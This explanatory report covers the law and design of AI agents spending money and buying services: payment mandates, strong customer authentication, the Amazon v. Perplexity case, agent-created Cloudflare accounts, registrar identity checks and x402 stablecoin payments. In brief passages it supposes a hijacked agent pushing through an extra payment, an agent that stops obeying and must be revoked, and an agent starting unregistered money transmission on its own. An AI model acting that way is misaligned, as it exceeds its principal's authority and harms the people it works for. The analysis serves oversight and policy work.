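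Suppose Lena approves an open payment mandate that lets her agent spend up to $5,000 with a supplier called Harbor Paper and expires after seven days. She will pay by company card, because AP2 supported cards first and bank transfers were planned for later. Harbor Paper also has to produce a signed order, which a supplier that only emails PDF invoices can't do today.

| What the agent tries | Does it pass? | What decides it |
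|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to Harbor Paper on day two | Yes | The payee is on the list, the amount is under the maximum and the mandate hasn't expired |
| Two payments of $2,600 to Harbor Paper | The first does; the second depends on how the mandate expresses the limit | Each is under $5,000, but together they come to $5,200 |
| $4,800 to "Harbour Paper" | No, if the mandate lists the right supplier | The payee isn't on the list |
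| $4,800 from a sub-agent on day five, after Lena revoked the mandate on day three | No with the sub-agent's own key, quite possibly yes with the main agent's key | Whose key the signature matches, and whether the wallet knows she revoked it |

The mandate would block the $48,000 payment from the misread invoice, which is the error that would have hurt Lena most. It would allow the $4,800 payment, even if she had already paid the invoice by hand. A human assistant who knew she had paid would have no actual authority to pay again, but the wallet checks only the limits in the mandate. AP2 lets people define new kinds of limits, such as "only if the invoice is unpaid". But a company whose software doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed, so Lena couldn't use the new one until the companies checking her payment supported it.

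Whether the second $2,600 payment passes depends on what Lena meant by "up to $5,000". If she meant $5,000 in total, the mandate should allow repeat payments with a $5,000 budget. The second payment then fails, if someone keeps a running total. If the mandate allows repeat payments without a budget, both payments pass.

If the mandate doesn't mention repeat payments, under the rules the agent is not supposed to use it again unless its first attempt failed. The wallet, the network and the processor may reject a second use, but they don't have to. A hijacked agent could therefore get a second payment through. Harbor Paper might still stop it, because AP2's check on items doesn't let an agent split one approved shopping list across two orders.

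Software compares the payee with the list exactly, so it can tell Harbor Paper from Harbour Paper. But the agent drafts the mandate. If it copied the name from a fake invoice and Lena approved the screen without noticing the extra letter, a payment to the impostor passes and a payment to the real supplier fails. Each merchant is also supposed to have a unique identifier, which would help if somebody reliable assigned it. AP2 doesn't specify who assigns it, and its example of an approved payee leaves it out.

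### Revocation and sub-agents

AP2 doesn't yet have rules for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The open mandate includes the main agent's public key, so a sub-agent that signs with its own key fails the check. If the main agent shares its private key, the sub-agent's signature passes. South describes a more general problem, in which agents hand tasks to other agents without a clear mechanism for narrowing the permissions at each step. Lena might want the sub-agent to spend at most $500 of the $5,000, but AP2 has no standard way for the main agent to pass on that smaller limit.

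Revocation is a bigger gap. An AP2 mandate can have an expiry time, which the specification recommends making as short as the task allows, but no standard message cancels a mandate early. The agent's provider is supposed to let users manage their active mandates. That works if the agent obeys, but someone may be revoking a mandate because the agent has stopped obeying. AP2 allows, but does not require, a mandate to include a link to an online list of cancelled credentials, which the wallet could check before each payment.

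In the meantime, Lena can block the card or tell the wallet to stop paying. The sub-agent's mandate will still be valid on day five, but its payments won't go through.

Agency law has a similar problem with human assistants. If Lena fires an assistant on day three, the assistant's actual authority ends once the assistant knows. Apparent authority lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe in it, so businesses tell their suppliers when a buyer leaves. A supplier that receives an unexpired mandate and cannot check whether it was cancelled would have a good argument that it was entitled to rely on the mandate. Courts would probably have to reach that result by treating the mandate as the company's own statement, because the software holds no authority that could end.

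### Strong customer authentication

In the EU and UK, a bank must also follow rules for confirming that the payer wants the payment. "Strong customer authentication" requires at least two independent factors from three categories: something the payer knows, has or is. A PIN and a registered phone would meet this requirement. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires this authentication for most electronic payments that the payer initiates, and the UK kept the rule after Brexit. US law has no general equivalent.

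Suppose Lena's company were in Dublin, with the same limits in euros. She could consent in advance, because the directive lets a payer agree to a single payment or a series of payments in a form agreed with the bank. Authentication is harder because, for online payments, the bank must link it to a specific amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. This requirement is called dynamic linking. A closed mandate for €4,800 to Harbor Paper could meet it if Lena approves the mandate with two factors. An open mandate for "up to €5,000" has no specific amount, and AP2's documentation doesn't explain how such a mandate would meet the requirement.

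There are several ways around this, none designed for AI agents:

- **A card block.** Hotels and car-rental firms often don't know the final bill in advance, so the rules let a cardholder authenticate an exact amount for the bank to block. Lena could approve a block of €5,000 for Harbor Paper, and the supplier could then charge €4,800. This is close to what she wants, but it ties up the money in the meantime.
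- **A trusted payee.** Lena can authenticate once to put Harbor Paper on a list at her bank, if the bank offers this. The bank may then skip authentication for later payments to that supplier. This exemption has no upper limit, so the €5,000 cap would have to come from somewhere else.
- **A recurring payment.** She authenticates the first payment in a series, and later ones need no authentication if the payee and the amount stay the same. That suits rent better than invoices.
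- **A corporate payment system.** Banks may skip the usual authentication for companies that pay through dedicated systems closed to consumers, if the regulator is satisfied that these are at least as secure. This is probably the best fit for a company's agent, and it isn't available to an individual who wants an agent to buy concert tickets.

Merchant-initiated payments are another possibility, but they don't seem to cover purchases that an agent starts. When a customer signs up for a subscription, the customer authenticates the agreement, and the merchant then charges the card without further action from the customer. If Lena's agent chooses when to buy and places the order, her company's software starts the payment. If software is the company's instrument, the company has started the payment. It then appears to be a payment by the payer, which needs authentication unless an exemption applies.

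As with a digital ID, an agent with Lena's PIN and access to her phone could pass the check itself, but Lena would probably be breaking her duty to keep those credentials safe.

### When the site doesn't want the agent

A mandate records what Lena permits, but it doesn't oblige anyone to deal with her agent. The leading US case on this is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

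Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them, and Amazon sued in November 2025. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law.

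On 9 March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon hadn't given any, whether or not the users had. On that view, Lena's permission covers only her side of the transaction, and the site can still refuse.

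On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order, holding that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, the court reasoned that the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. The court didn't hold that a user's permission binds Amazon.

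This is close to the Restatement's view of software as an instrument, but the facts may have made that conclusion easier to reach. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user. An agent that shops alone for a week under an open mandate fits that description less well. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges also noted the limits of their holding.

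The ruling covers only one preliminary order under two computer-access laws. A website can still forbid agents in its terms, close the accounts of customers who break those terms, or block agents it recognizes. AP2 also lets merchants work only with agents they trust. A merchant that doesn't accept mandates can return an error saying so, and Lena may then have to place the order herself.

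## Domain names and cloud accounts bought by agents

To fool Lena or her agent, the fake supplier "Harbour Paper" needs an invoice, a web address that looks right and a site that loads when someone checks. A fake bank login page and a shop that takes card payments but ships nothing also need a convincing address and a working site. Know-your-customer (KYC) law requires the bank that receives the stolen money to verify its customer's identity, but it doesn't cover the firms that sold the address and the hosting.

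Honest companies buy from the same firms, and since April 2026 an agent has been able to do nearly all of the buying.

### The Cloudflare and Stripe arrangement

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which sells domain names and hosting as well as filtering traffic, began letting agents open accounts through the payment company Stripe. Cloudflare (2026) describes a protocol with three parts: discovery, authorization and payment. If Lena wanted a website for her company, it would go like this:

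1. Lena installs Stripe's command-line tool, logs in to Stripe and tells her coding agent to build a site on a new domain.
2. The agent requests a catalog of services and picks Cloudflare's registrar from it. Lena doesn't need to have heard of Cloudflare.
3. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for who she is. If her email address already has a Cloudflare account, she sees an ordinary OAuth screen and grants access. If it doesn't, Cloudflare creates an account for her without a sign-up page.
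4. Cloudflare sends back credentials, which Stripe's tool stores and the agent can use.
5. Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees her card number. If she has no card on file, the agent asks her to add one.
6. The agent registers the domain and publishes the site.

Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in this design, so Cloudflare may end up relying on many different companies' logins. At launch, Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required a human to create a cloud account, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*. But Stripe's catalog has grown to more than 60 providers, and at least four of them sell domains.

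The default spending cap is $100 a month for each provider. Stripe explains in its documentation that providers don't share this budget, so an agent that uses three can spend $300 a month. The default seems to vary, since Kernel, another provider in the catalog, says it is often $50. The cap protects Lena from a large bill but does little to stop someone who wants to set up fake sites, because $100 buys eleven .com names at the $8.57 price in Cloudflare's examples.

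The cap also doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong name, and Cloudflare doesn't refund completed registrations. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the prompt specifies superseal.club but the agent registers superseal.cc.

It is less clear who accepts the terms of service. Cloudflare says a human must. But Stripe's tool has a setting, meant for scripts and agents, that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. Stripe (2026) also treats the decision to use a provider as acceptance of its terms. So an agent could probably accept Cloudflare's terms before Lena has seen them. Stripe's terms also make her responsible for purchases that go beyond what she authorised.

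*Registrar API*, Cloudflare's guide to buying domains through software, lists a default registration contact as a requirement for the account. Cloudflare notes elsewhere that the account owner must set up this contact and accept a registration agreement in the dashboard, because software can't do it. That is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which promises that nobody needs to visit the dashboard. A purchase request can also include its own contact details, so an agent may be able to supply the registrant's name itself.

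### What Stripe has verified, and what Cloudflare learns

"Stripe attests to the user's identity" means at least that someone logged in to a Stripe account with a certain email address, but it could mean more. In its terms, Stripe says only that it and its service providers "may verify your identity". If Lena's company already takes card payments through Stripe, Stripe has checked the company for that purpose. A developer who opened a Stripe account yesterday to try the tool may have given Stripe much less proof of identity.

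Stripe's newer instructions for platforms that want to offer the same service, *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, are a little more specific. Stripe warns that it might require a legal name, a date of birth and a code sent by email. It also gives a verified email address as an example of "KYC information", though no bank could open an account with only a verified email address.

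Stripe may pass Cloudflare a name, an email address, a Stripe account number and the payment token, but that list doesn't include the result of any identity check. Cloudflare may therefore be unable to tell a company that Stripe has examined from an unverified person with a working email address.

It is also somewhat unclear who the customer is. Stripe's terms are with "the individual using Stripe Projects", who must be acting for business purposes, and make that individual the provider's customer. But Lena wanted the account for her company. Mestci (2026), in *Stripe*, reports that the account belongs to the developer, not to Stripe. That helps if Stripe shuts the service down, but it doesn't settle whether the account belongs to Lena or to the company. If she sold her shares and left, she and the company might disagree about who owns the website.

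### Accounts that nobody owns for an hour

On 19 June Cloudflare went further and let agents publish a site without any customer. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that a sign-up page stops an agent working in the background with no human watching. Now, when such an agent tries to publish without logging in, Cloudflare's tool prompts it to retry with the word "temporary" in the command. Cloudflare then creates an account, puts the site online and gives the agent a link.

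Lena has 60 minutes to open the link, log in or sign up, and finish claiming the account. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes it along with everything in it. Anyone who has the link can claim the account, so if an agent posts it in a shared chat, someone else could take over the site.

Cloudflare sets the software a puzzle instead of checking who is behind it. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the software must compute a long chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Each hash depends on the one before, so splitting a chain among several machines doesn't speed it up. With the settings in Cloudflare's example, the chain has 8,000 × 2,000 = 16 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can probably finish in under a minute. The puzzle makes it slower to open thousands of accounts, and Cloudflare also limits how fast anyone can create them, but neither measure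 identifies who is asking.

The agent accepts the terms of service by continuing. If the US bank regulators' answer on unclaimed pension accounts applied here, Cloudflare would have no customer until someone claimed the account, even though the site would already be public.

Temporary accounts are less useful to a fraudster than the April arrangement because they can't buy a domain. The site's address ends in workers.dev, which a careful visitor wouldn't mistake for a bank's. But many people click on links without reading the address, and an hour is long enough to send a batch of text messages and collect some passwords. When the hour is up, the agent can ask for another account.

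### What a registrar must check

The registrant is the person or organization a domain is registered to, which needn't be whoever paid or placed the order. If Lena's agent enters her company's details, her company is the registrant. If her agent passes the job to a web-hosting firm's agent, which enters that firm's details, the hosting firm is the registrant and Lena's company is only using the name.

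For .com and other generic domains, the main rules come from a contract. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, accredits registrars, and ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) sets out what they must check within 15 days of a registration:

- The required contact details are all there and in the right format. Where it is practical, the parts of the postal address must also fit together, so that the street exists in the city.
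- Either the email address or the phone number works. The registrar sends a code to one of them, and the registrant has to return it.

If the registrant doesn't answer the registrar, the registrar must verify the contact details manually or suspend the domain, but it doesn't have to establish that the registrant exists. Cloudflare's developer guide includes a sample order that registers a domain to Ada Lovelace of 123 Main Street, Austin. An order like that could well go through if the email address worked.

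An agent that can read the mailbox can return the code itself, as it can when it opens a bank account. The registrar doesn't need to recheck contact details it has already verified unless it has reason to doubt them, so one code could cover forty domains.

A domain can work from the first minute, but the registrar has 15 days to check it, which is a very long time for a fake bank site to be online. Since April 2024, registrars have also had to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse of the domain name system (ICANN, 2024). That duty is useful, but it mostly begins after somebody has noticed the site.

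### Article 28 of the NIS2 directive

Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, sets rules on registration data for the registries that run domains such as .de and the firms that sell domain names to the public, including foreign firms that offer their services in the EU. They must keep "accurate and complete" data, including the registrant's name, email address and phone number. They must also publish their procedures for verifying the data, make the non-personal part public, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

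The directive doesn't specify how to verify a name, although this requirement sounds much stricter than ICANN's contract. The directive's preamble says that firms should check at least one way of contacting the registrant, and emailing a code would satisfy that. The directive doesn't set a deadline for the check.

Much therefore depends on national law. Countries had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into effect, and most were late. Belgium met the deadline, but Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Denmark's registry was checking the identity of people who register .dk names years before NIS2, while a registrar in another country might only have to test an email address. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse*, an opinion piece, argues that the EU's guidelines now go further than ICANN's contracts and that ICANN should apply similar standards worldwide.

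### The same company at a bank and at a registrar

If Lena's company used the same agent to open a bank account and buy a domain, the bank would have to do much more than the domain registrar to verify who was behind the agent.

| Item | US bank | Registrar under ICANN's agreement | Registrar under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the company exists | Verifies it, for example from articles of incorporation | No check | Must keep an accurate name, by a method the directive leaves open |
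| Address | Collects a physical business address | Checks the format, and whether the parts fit together | Not on the directive's list |
| Taxpayer number | Collects it | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| Lena, as owner | Identifies and verifies her at the first account | No check | No check |
| Email or phone | Needn't test either | Tests one | Collects both and should test at least one |
| When | Gets the details before opening, verifies within a reasonable time | Within 15 days after registration | No deadline in the directive |
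| Afterwards | Monitors the account and reports suspicious activity | Acts against abuse | Answers justified requests for data |

Sanctions law applies to US registrars as well as US banks, but a registrar has only an unverified name to check against the sanctions list.

The registrar does more than the bank in only one row of the table, where it tests an email address or phone number, and an agent passes that check most easily. A bank also can't find the missing information by looking up the company's domain, because Cloudflare hides the registrant's personal details from public searches by default where the registry allows it, and other registrars commonly do the same.

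### Would identity checks reduce abuse?

The argument for extending identity checks to registrars and cloud firms is that they see a fraud earlier than the bank does. By the time a bank notices odd payments, the victims have already paid. A registrar could stop the false site before it opens, or at least give investigators a real name. Agents arguably make this more urgent, because someone who couldn't write a script to buy and set up fifty sites can now ask an agent to do it.

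The best evidence comes from a two-year study called INFERMAL, which KOR Labs carried out for ICANN. As ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) explains, the researchers compared more than 29,000 domains, half of them malicious, across 73 features of the services that sold them. They wanted to know why criminals cluster at certain registrars. *INFERMAL* (2025) reports these associations:

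| Feature of the seller | Change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Software can register domains or create accounts | 401% more |
| Free services such as web hosting | 88% more |
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Strict restrictions on registration | 63% fewer |

An increase of 401% means about five times as many, and it is associated with the kind of access that Cloudflare has opened to agents. But the regression doesn't prove that this access caused the abuse. Registrars that let software place orders may attract criminals for other reasons that the researchers couldn't measure. The finding also suggests that many phishers were automating their purchases without AI agents. Agents probably matter most to fraudsters with few technical skills.

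The 63% figure is the strongest support for identity checks, but it is weaker than it looks because "strict restrictions" are not the same as passport checks. In a summary of the study, M3AAWG, an industry body that works against online abuse, groups strict registration policies with required email or phone validation. Some of the benefit might therefore come from checks that registrars already have to make.

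More accurate records may also not help. When ICANN sampled registration records in 2018, about 98% had a working email address or phone number, yet phishing was still common. More encouragingly, Denmark's registry reported a sharp fall in suspected fake shops after it began checking identities in 2017. But some of those shops may have moved to another domain ending, in which case the checks would have helped Danish shoppers more than anyone else.

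Cost is a serious objection to checking the buyers of such a cheap product. Cloudflare sells domains without a markup, so a check that cost one dollar would add about 12% to the price of an $8.57 name. The higher price might itself deter some phishers, since the study found that they are sensitive to price, but the honest majority of customers would pay it too.

The effects on privacy and speech are harder to measure. Registrars would have to store copies of millions of people's identity documents, and some registrars would lose them. People also use domains to criticize governments and employers, and a dissident may have good reason not to give a registrar a passport. US courts protect anonymous political speech, so a law that required every American to show ID before publishing a website would face a constitutional challenge. Checks on buyers also do not stop criminals from putting phishing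 pages on hacked sites.

A sensible compromise would be to check identity only when the risk is higher. A registrar could sell Lena one domain after verifying an emailed code, but ask for proof of identity if her agent orders thirty or if a name closely resembles a bank's. It could also withhold the lookalike name until the check is done. The study found that the speed of takedowns made little difference, probably because phishers can steal enough in a short time, so checking before a site opens is likely to help more than responding faster afterwards.

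### The US proposal on cloud customers

The US has considered rules similar to KYC for cloud firms. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers of US cloud services, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's January 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to work out which customers are foreign, verify who they are and identify their beneficial owners, using a 25% ownership threshold like the one banks use. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

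The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The AI reporting duty was based partly on a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer checks are based on the 2021 order, which stayed in force.

Even if the department finished the rule as proposed, it would change little for Lena, because she is American and Cloudflare would only need to establish that. The proposal excluded firms that only register domain names, on the grounds that they don't provide computing. It did include free and trial services, so it could apply to Cloudflare's temporary accounts. Cloudflare would then need to find out whether the customer is foreign before anyone has claimed the account.

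## Payments from wallets that need no account

Lena's agent can also pay without a card or an account at any firm. It needs a self-custodied wallet, whose keys the agent or its user holds, and some stablecoins.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its price equal to that of another asset, usually the US dollar. Circle, for example, takes in dollars from its customers, issues the same number of USDC tokens and promises to buy them back at the same price. A program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, records how many tokens each address holds. As FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) explains, a user gets an address by generating a key pair. An agent can do that in under a second without anyone's permission.

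To spend the tokens, the agent signs an instruction with the private key. The program on the blockchain checks the signature and the balance, and has no field for a name. Some agents hold the key themselves. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the AI model either controls the key directly or has delegated authority to sign.

Many people instead leave their keys with an exchange or another firm, in what is usually called a hosted wallet. The firm must generally find out who its customers are.

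### One x402 payment, step by step

The best-known way for agents to pay without an account is x402, which the US crypto exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had hardly been used. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying data from a weather service. Suppose Lena's agent needs a forecast before it schedules a delivery, and the forecast costs one cent.

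1. The agent asks the weather service for the forecast.
2. The service replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization to move one cent of USDC from its own address to that address. It repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. The service passes the authorization to a facilitator, a firm that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature and the balance.
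5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the processing fee, or "gas". The USDC program moves the cent.
6. The service sends the forecast.

The last two steps can overlap. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that a seller may prepare the data before the payment settles, which makes x402 fast but creates security bugs.

None of the six steps requires anyone to ask who Lena is, although several parties could.

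| Party | What it could check | US duty to identify the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that hosts the agent, if any | Its own customer | None from hosting alone |
| Wallet provider, if any | Its own customer | Yes if it holds the key, no if it only supplies software |
| Exchange that sold the stablecoins | The buyer | Yes |
| Weather service | Any credential it asks the agent for | None |
| Facilitator | The paying address, or a credential | Probably none |
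| Circle, the issuer | The paying address | Only if the payer is its direct customer |
| Operators of the blockchain | The paying address | None |

If Lena's company bought its stablecoins on a US exchange, the exchange knows who the company is, and an investigator could follow the public ledger back from the weather service to that exchange. Tracing the payment is much harder if the agent earned its stablecoins by selling something to other agents, because it could then spend them on data and computing without ever dealing with a firm that has to identify it.

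### How much of the traffic is real

Published counts of x402 payments reach hundreds of millions, but most of those payments weren't purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, one of the two blockchains they studied, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They then traced the money between addresses to see whether it reached anyone outside the payer's own group.

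In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between addresses that appeared to be linked, for example because the same unusual source had funded them. Only 15% went to an address with no visible link to the payer.

The closed loops and self-payments accounted for 54% of the money. That leaves at most $20.3 million that might be real, or about $72,000 a day. Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. The two figures are so far apart because the blockchain doesn't show who controls an address. A company that legitimately tops up its customers' agents from one treasury looks much like a company that pays itself.

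Faking the traffic is also cheap. Facilitators pay the gas, and Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count on Base for about $355,583. They found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, the other blockchain, with a looser method that probably overcounts.

Few sellers have earned much from wallets that need no account. Coinbase's catalog listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10. Alipay's ordinary customer accounts carried almost as many agent payments in one week as Base did in nine months. Payments without accounts are therefore a small part of what agents do with money now, though a rule written today would still apply if they grew.

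Future counts from the ledger may be even harder to interpret. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival design from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, lets an agent put down a deposit and then pay with signed vouchers that never appear individually on the blockchain.

### Three agents under FinCEN's 2019 guidance

US anti-money-laundering law applies mainly to firms that handle other people's money. A money transmitter is, roughly, anyone in the business of accepting money or a substitute for it from one person and sending it to another person or place. Exchanges, hosted wallet providers and, at present, stablecoin issuers are money transmitters. They must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity. They must also have procedures for verifying customers, though their duty to identify customers is less extensive than a bank's.

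In 2019 FinCEN explained how this definition applies to businesses that use virtual currency. For wallets, FinCEN considers four things: who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether an intermediary has total independent control over the money. The guidance doesn't discuss AI agents, but how it applies to them is fairly clear in some cases.

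**Lena's own agent.** The company owns the stablecoins, the key is on the office laptop, and the agent buys forecasts for the company. FinCEN doesn't treat someone who uses a self-custodied wallet to buy goods or services for themselves as a money transmitter. The agent is the company's instrument, so the company is spending its own money. This holds however many payments the agent makes and however little Lena supervises it.

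A bookkeeping service that runs agents for clients is probably a money transmitter if it holds the clients' keys and pays their suppliers, because it then looks like a hosted wallet provider. It could argue that it is exempt because the payments are an integral part of another service, but that is harder when clients mainly want it to pay people. If the clients hold the keys and the service only supplies software, it isn't a money transmitter. Under the guidance, a provider that holds one of two keys isn't a money transmitter either if a payment needs both.

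The difficult case is a wallet that lets the service's agent spend up to $5,000 on its own, while the client can withdraw the money or cancel the permission at any time. The service doesn't have total control, because the client could empty the wallet first. But until the client withdraws the money or cancels the permission, the service can send the client's money to third parties without asking. FinCEN's four factors support conflicting conclusions about this arrangement, which many people will want from an agent.

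Suppose an agent offers to accept stablecoins from anyone and forward them to anyone else for a 1% fee. This is money transmission, and whoever runs the agent as a business is the transmitter. FinCEN's guidance reaches the same conclusion about the owners of cryptocurrency kiosks and extends it to decentralized applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A person who forwards funds occasionally and without profit is not a money transmitter.

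Lena's company could end up in the third case by accident. If she told a capable agent to "earn something from the spare cash", it might start forwarding payments for a fee, which would make the company an unregistered money transmitter. The main federal crime requires that someone knowingly ran the business, but the company would have a duty to register whether or not Lena knew what the agent was doing.

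### Is the infrastructure operator the regulated firm?

An agent can't register with FinCEN. When an agent uses a hosted wallet, the regulated firm is the wallet's operator, which holds the keys. With x402, though, the company operating the infrastructure is in most cases not the regulated firm.

The facilitator is the nearest thing to a payment company in the weather example. It checks each payment and submits it to the blockchain. Lena's agent has already signed the amount and the recipient's address, so the facilitator can refuse to relay the payment but can't send it elsewhere. Under FinCEN's factors, it never accepts the money and probably counts as a supplier of communication services. No court or regulator seems to have decided this for x402. A facilitator that collected the money first and paid sellers later would have a much weaker claim to that status.

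"Infrastructure operator" is too broad a description for a company like Coinbase, which designed the x402 protocol, runs the main catalog of sellers and is also a regulated exchange. As an exchange, it has duties towards people who buy or store cryptocurrency with it, but publishing a protocol or listing sellers such as weather services doesn't create those duties.

The operator rule also fails when there is no operator. Under the 2019 guidance, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to a decentralized application, its owners or operators, or both. But the underlying regulation covers only a "person", and someone who only writes and publishes software isn't transmitting money. If the forwarding agent's author has abandoned it and nobody can stop it, FinCEN may have no one to regulate.

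Whether a company controls the money is therefore a better test than whether it runs the infrastructure. The EU draws a similar line. From July 2027 its crypto firms may not offer anonymous accounts, but the ban doesn't cover companies that supply self-custodied wallets and have no control over them. The version of the Clarity Act that the House passed in 2025 would have written this test into US law by protecting software developers who don't control other people's assets from being treated as money transmitters. The bill failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026), so these developers' status still depends largely on guidance that FinCEN could change.

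### Whom a stablecoin issuer would have to identify

A stablecoin's issuer is the only company with some involvement in every payment made with it. In June 2026, FinCEN and the agencies that supervise US banks and credit unions proposed rules under the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, that would require issuers to identify their customers much as banks do.

FinCEN proposes to limit the definition of an account to a formal relationship with the issuer. A trading firm that buys a million tokens from Circle would be Circle's customer. Lena's company would not be a customer if it bought a hundred of those tokens from an exchange, and neither would the weather service that received one cent's worth of them. Holding the token would not create an account, nor would a transfer that involves the issuer only through its program on the blockchain. The weather service could become a customer if it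 later asked Circle to redeem its tokens for dollars.

The best argument for this line is that identifying every recipient would be impractical. The program that records a transfer doesn't collect the information needed to verify an identity. If every transfer made the recipient a customer, issuers would have to identify users all over the world, which the agencies consider nearly impossible and think could "potentially cripple the industry".

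a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that supports the line, adds an argument from the text. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to identify account holders "with" the issuer, and a separate provision deals with blocking and freezing tokens. Congress would presumably have written the first provision differently if it had meant to include everyone who holds a token. The firm also cites the agencies' own estimate of about 50 issuers with an average of 1,000 direct customers each. That comes to 50,000 customers, compared with hundreds of millions of users worldwide.

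a16z discloses that it invests in stablecoin issuers, infrastructure providers and custodians, which would have to pay for wider checks. Its legal argument still seems right, but the firm also asks for a narrower rule than the agencies proposed. Under that rule, someone who redeems tokens only once wouldn't be a customer, much as a bank doesn't open an account for everyone who cashes a cashier's check. a16z points out that suspicious activity reporting, sanctions screening and the rules on larger transfers would still apply. That is fair for a single redemption, but redemption is one of the few times an unknown holder has to deal directly with the issuer.

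The figure of 50,000 customers can also support the case against the line. Many direct customers are exchanges and other financial firms, which are the easiest holders to identify. Most of the fraudsters and sanctions evaders are among the other holders. The agencies themselves list stablecoin cases involving North Korean IT workers, drug traffickers and investment scams, including one in which the government sought to seize $225 million. An issuer also has more control over its tokens than a central bank has over banknotes in circulation. Its program can stop a token from moving, so in principle it could refuse transfers to any address that nobody had vouched for.

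A wallet could carry proof that an approved firm had identified its owner, and the issuer's program could check the proof without learning the owner's name. a16z wants regulators to accept such proofs for direct customers. Requiring them from every holder would weaken the argument that checks are impossible. But it would also end wallets that need no account, because an agent couldn't receive money until an approved firm had identified its principal. That seems excessive for payments that average 32 cents. It would be more reasonable for large transfers, where a criminal has more to gain and the cost of a check matters less.

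### The travel rule

The US travel rule covers larger transfers, but it depends on a financial firm at each end. A bank or money transmitter that sends $3,000 or more for a customer must pass certain details, including the customer's name and address, to the next firm in the chain. A companion rule requires firms to collect and keep such records. FinCEN applies both rules to cryptocurrency.

If Lena's company paid its $4,800 paper invoice in stablecoins, the result would depend on who held the keys.

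| Payer's wallet | Supplier's wallet | What happens to the payer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Hosted | The payer's firm sends it to the supplier's firm |
| Hosted | Self-custodied | The payer's firm records it, but has no firm to send it to |
| Self-custodied | Hosted | The supplier's firm sees an address and may have to ask |
| Self-custodied | Self-custodied | Nobody has a duty to record it |

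The weather payment would fall below the threshold in every row. The average x402 payment on Base would have to be more than 9,000 times larger to reach $3,000. Agents that pay for each request have a legitimate reason to make tiny payments, which makes it harder to spot someone who has split a large payment to avoid the rule.

The EU is stricter, and since the end of 2024 its crypto firms have had to send these details with transfers of any size. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet that is supposedly theirs, the firm must also check that they own it. But money can still move between two self-custodied wallets with no firm involved.

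The US has been moving the other way. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the travel rule. They also wanted to clarify that the rules covered cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has dropped the plan. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the withdrawal took effect on 9 November 2026 and leaves both thresholds at $3,000.

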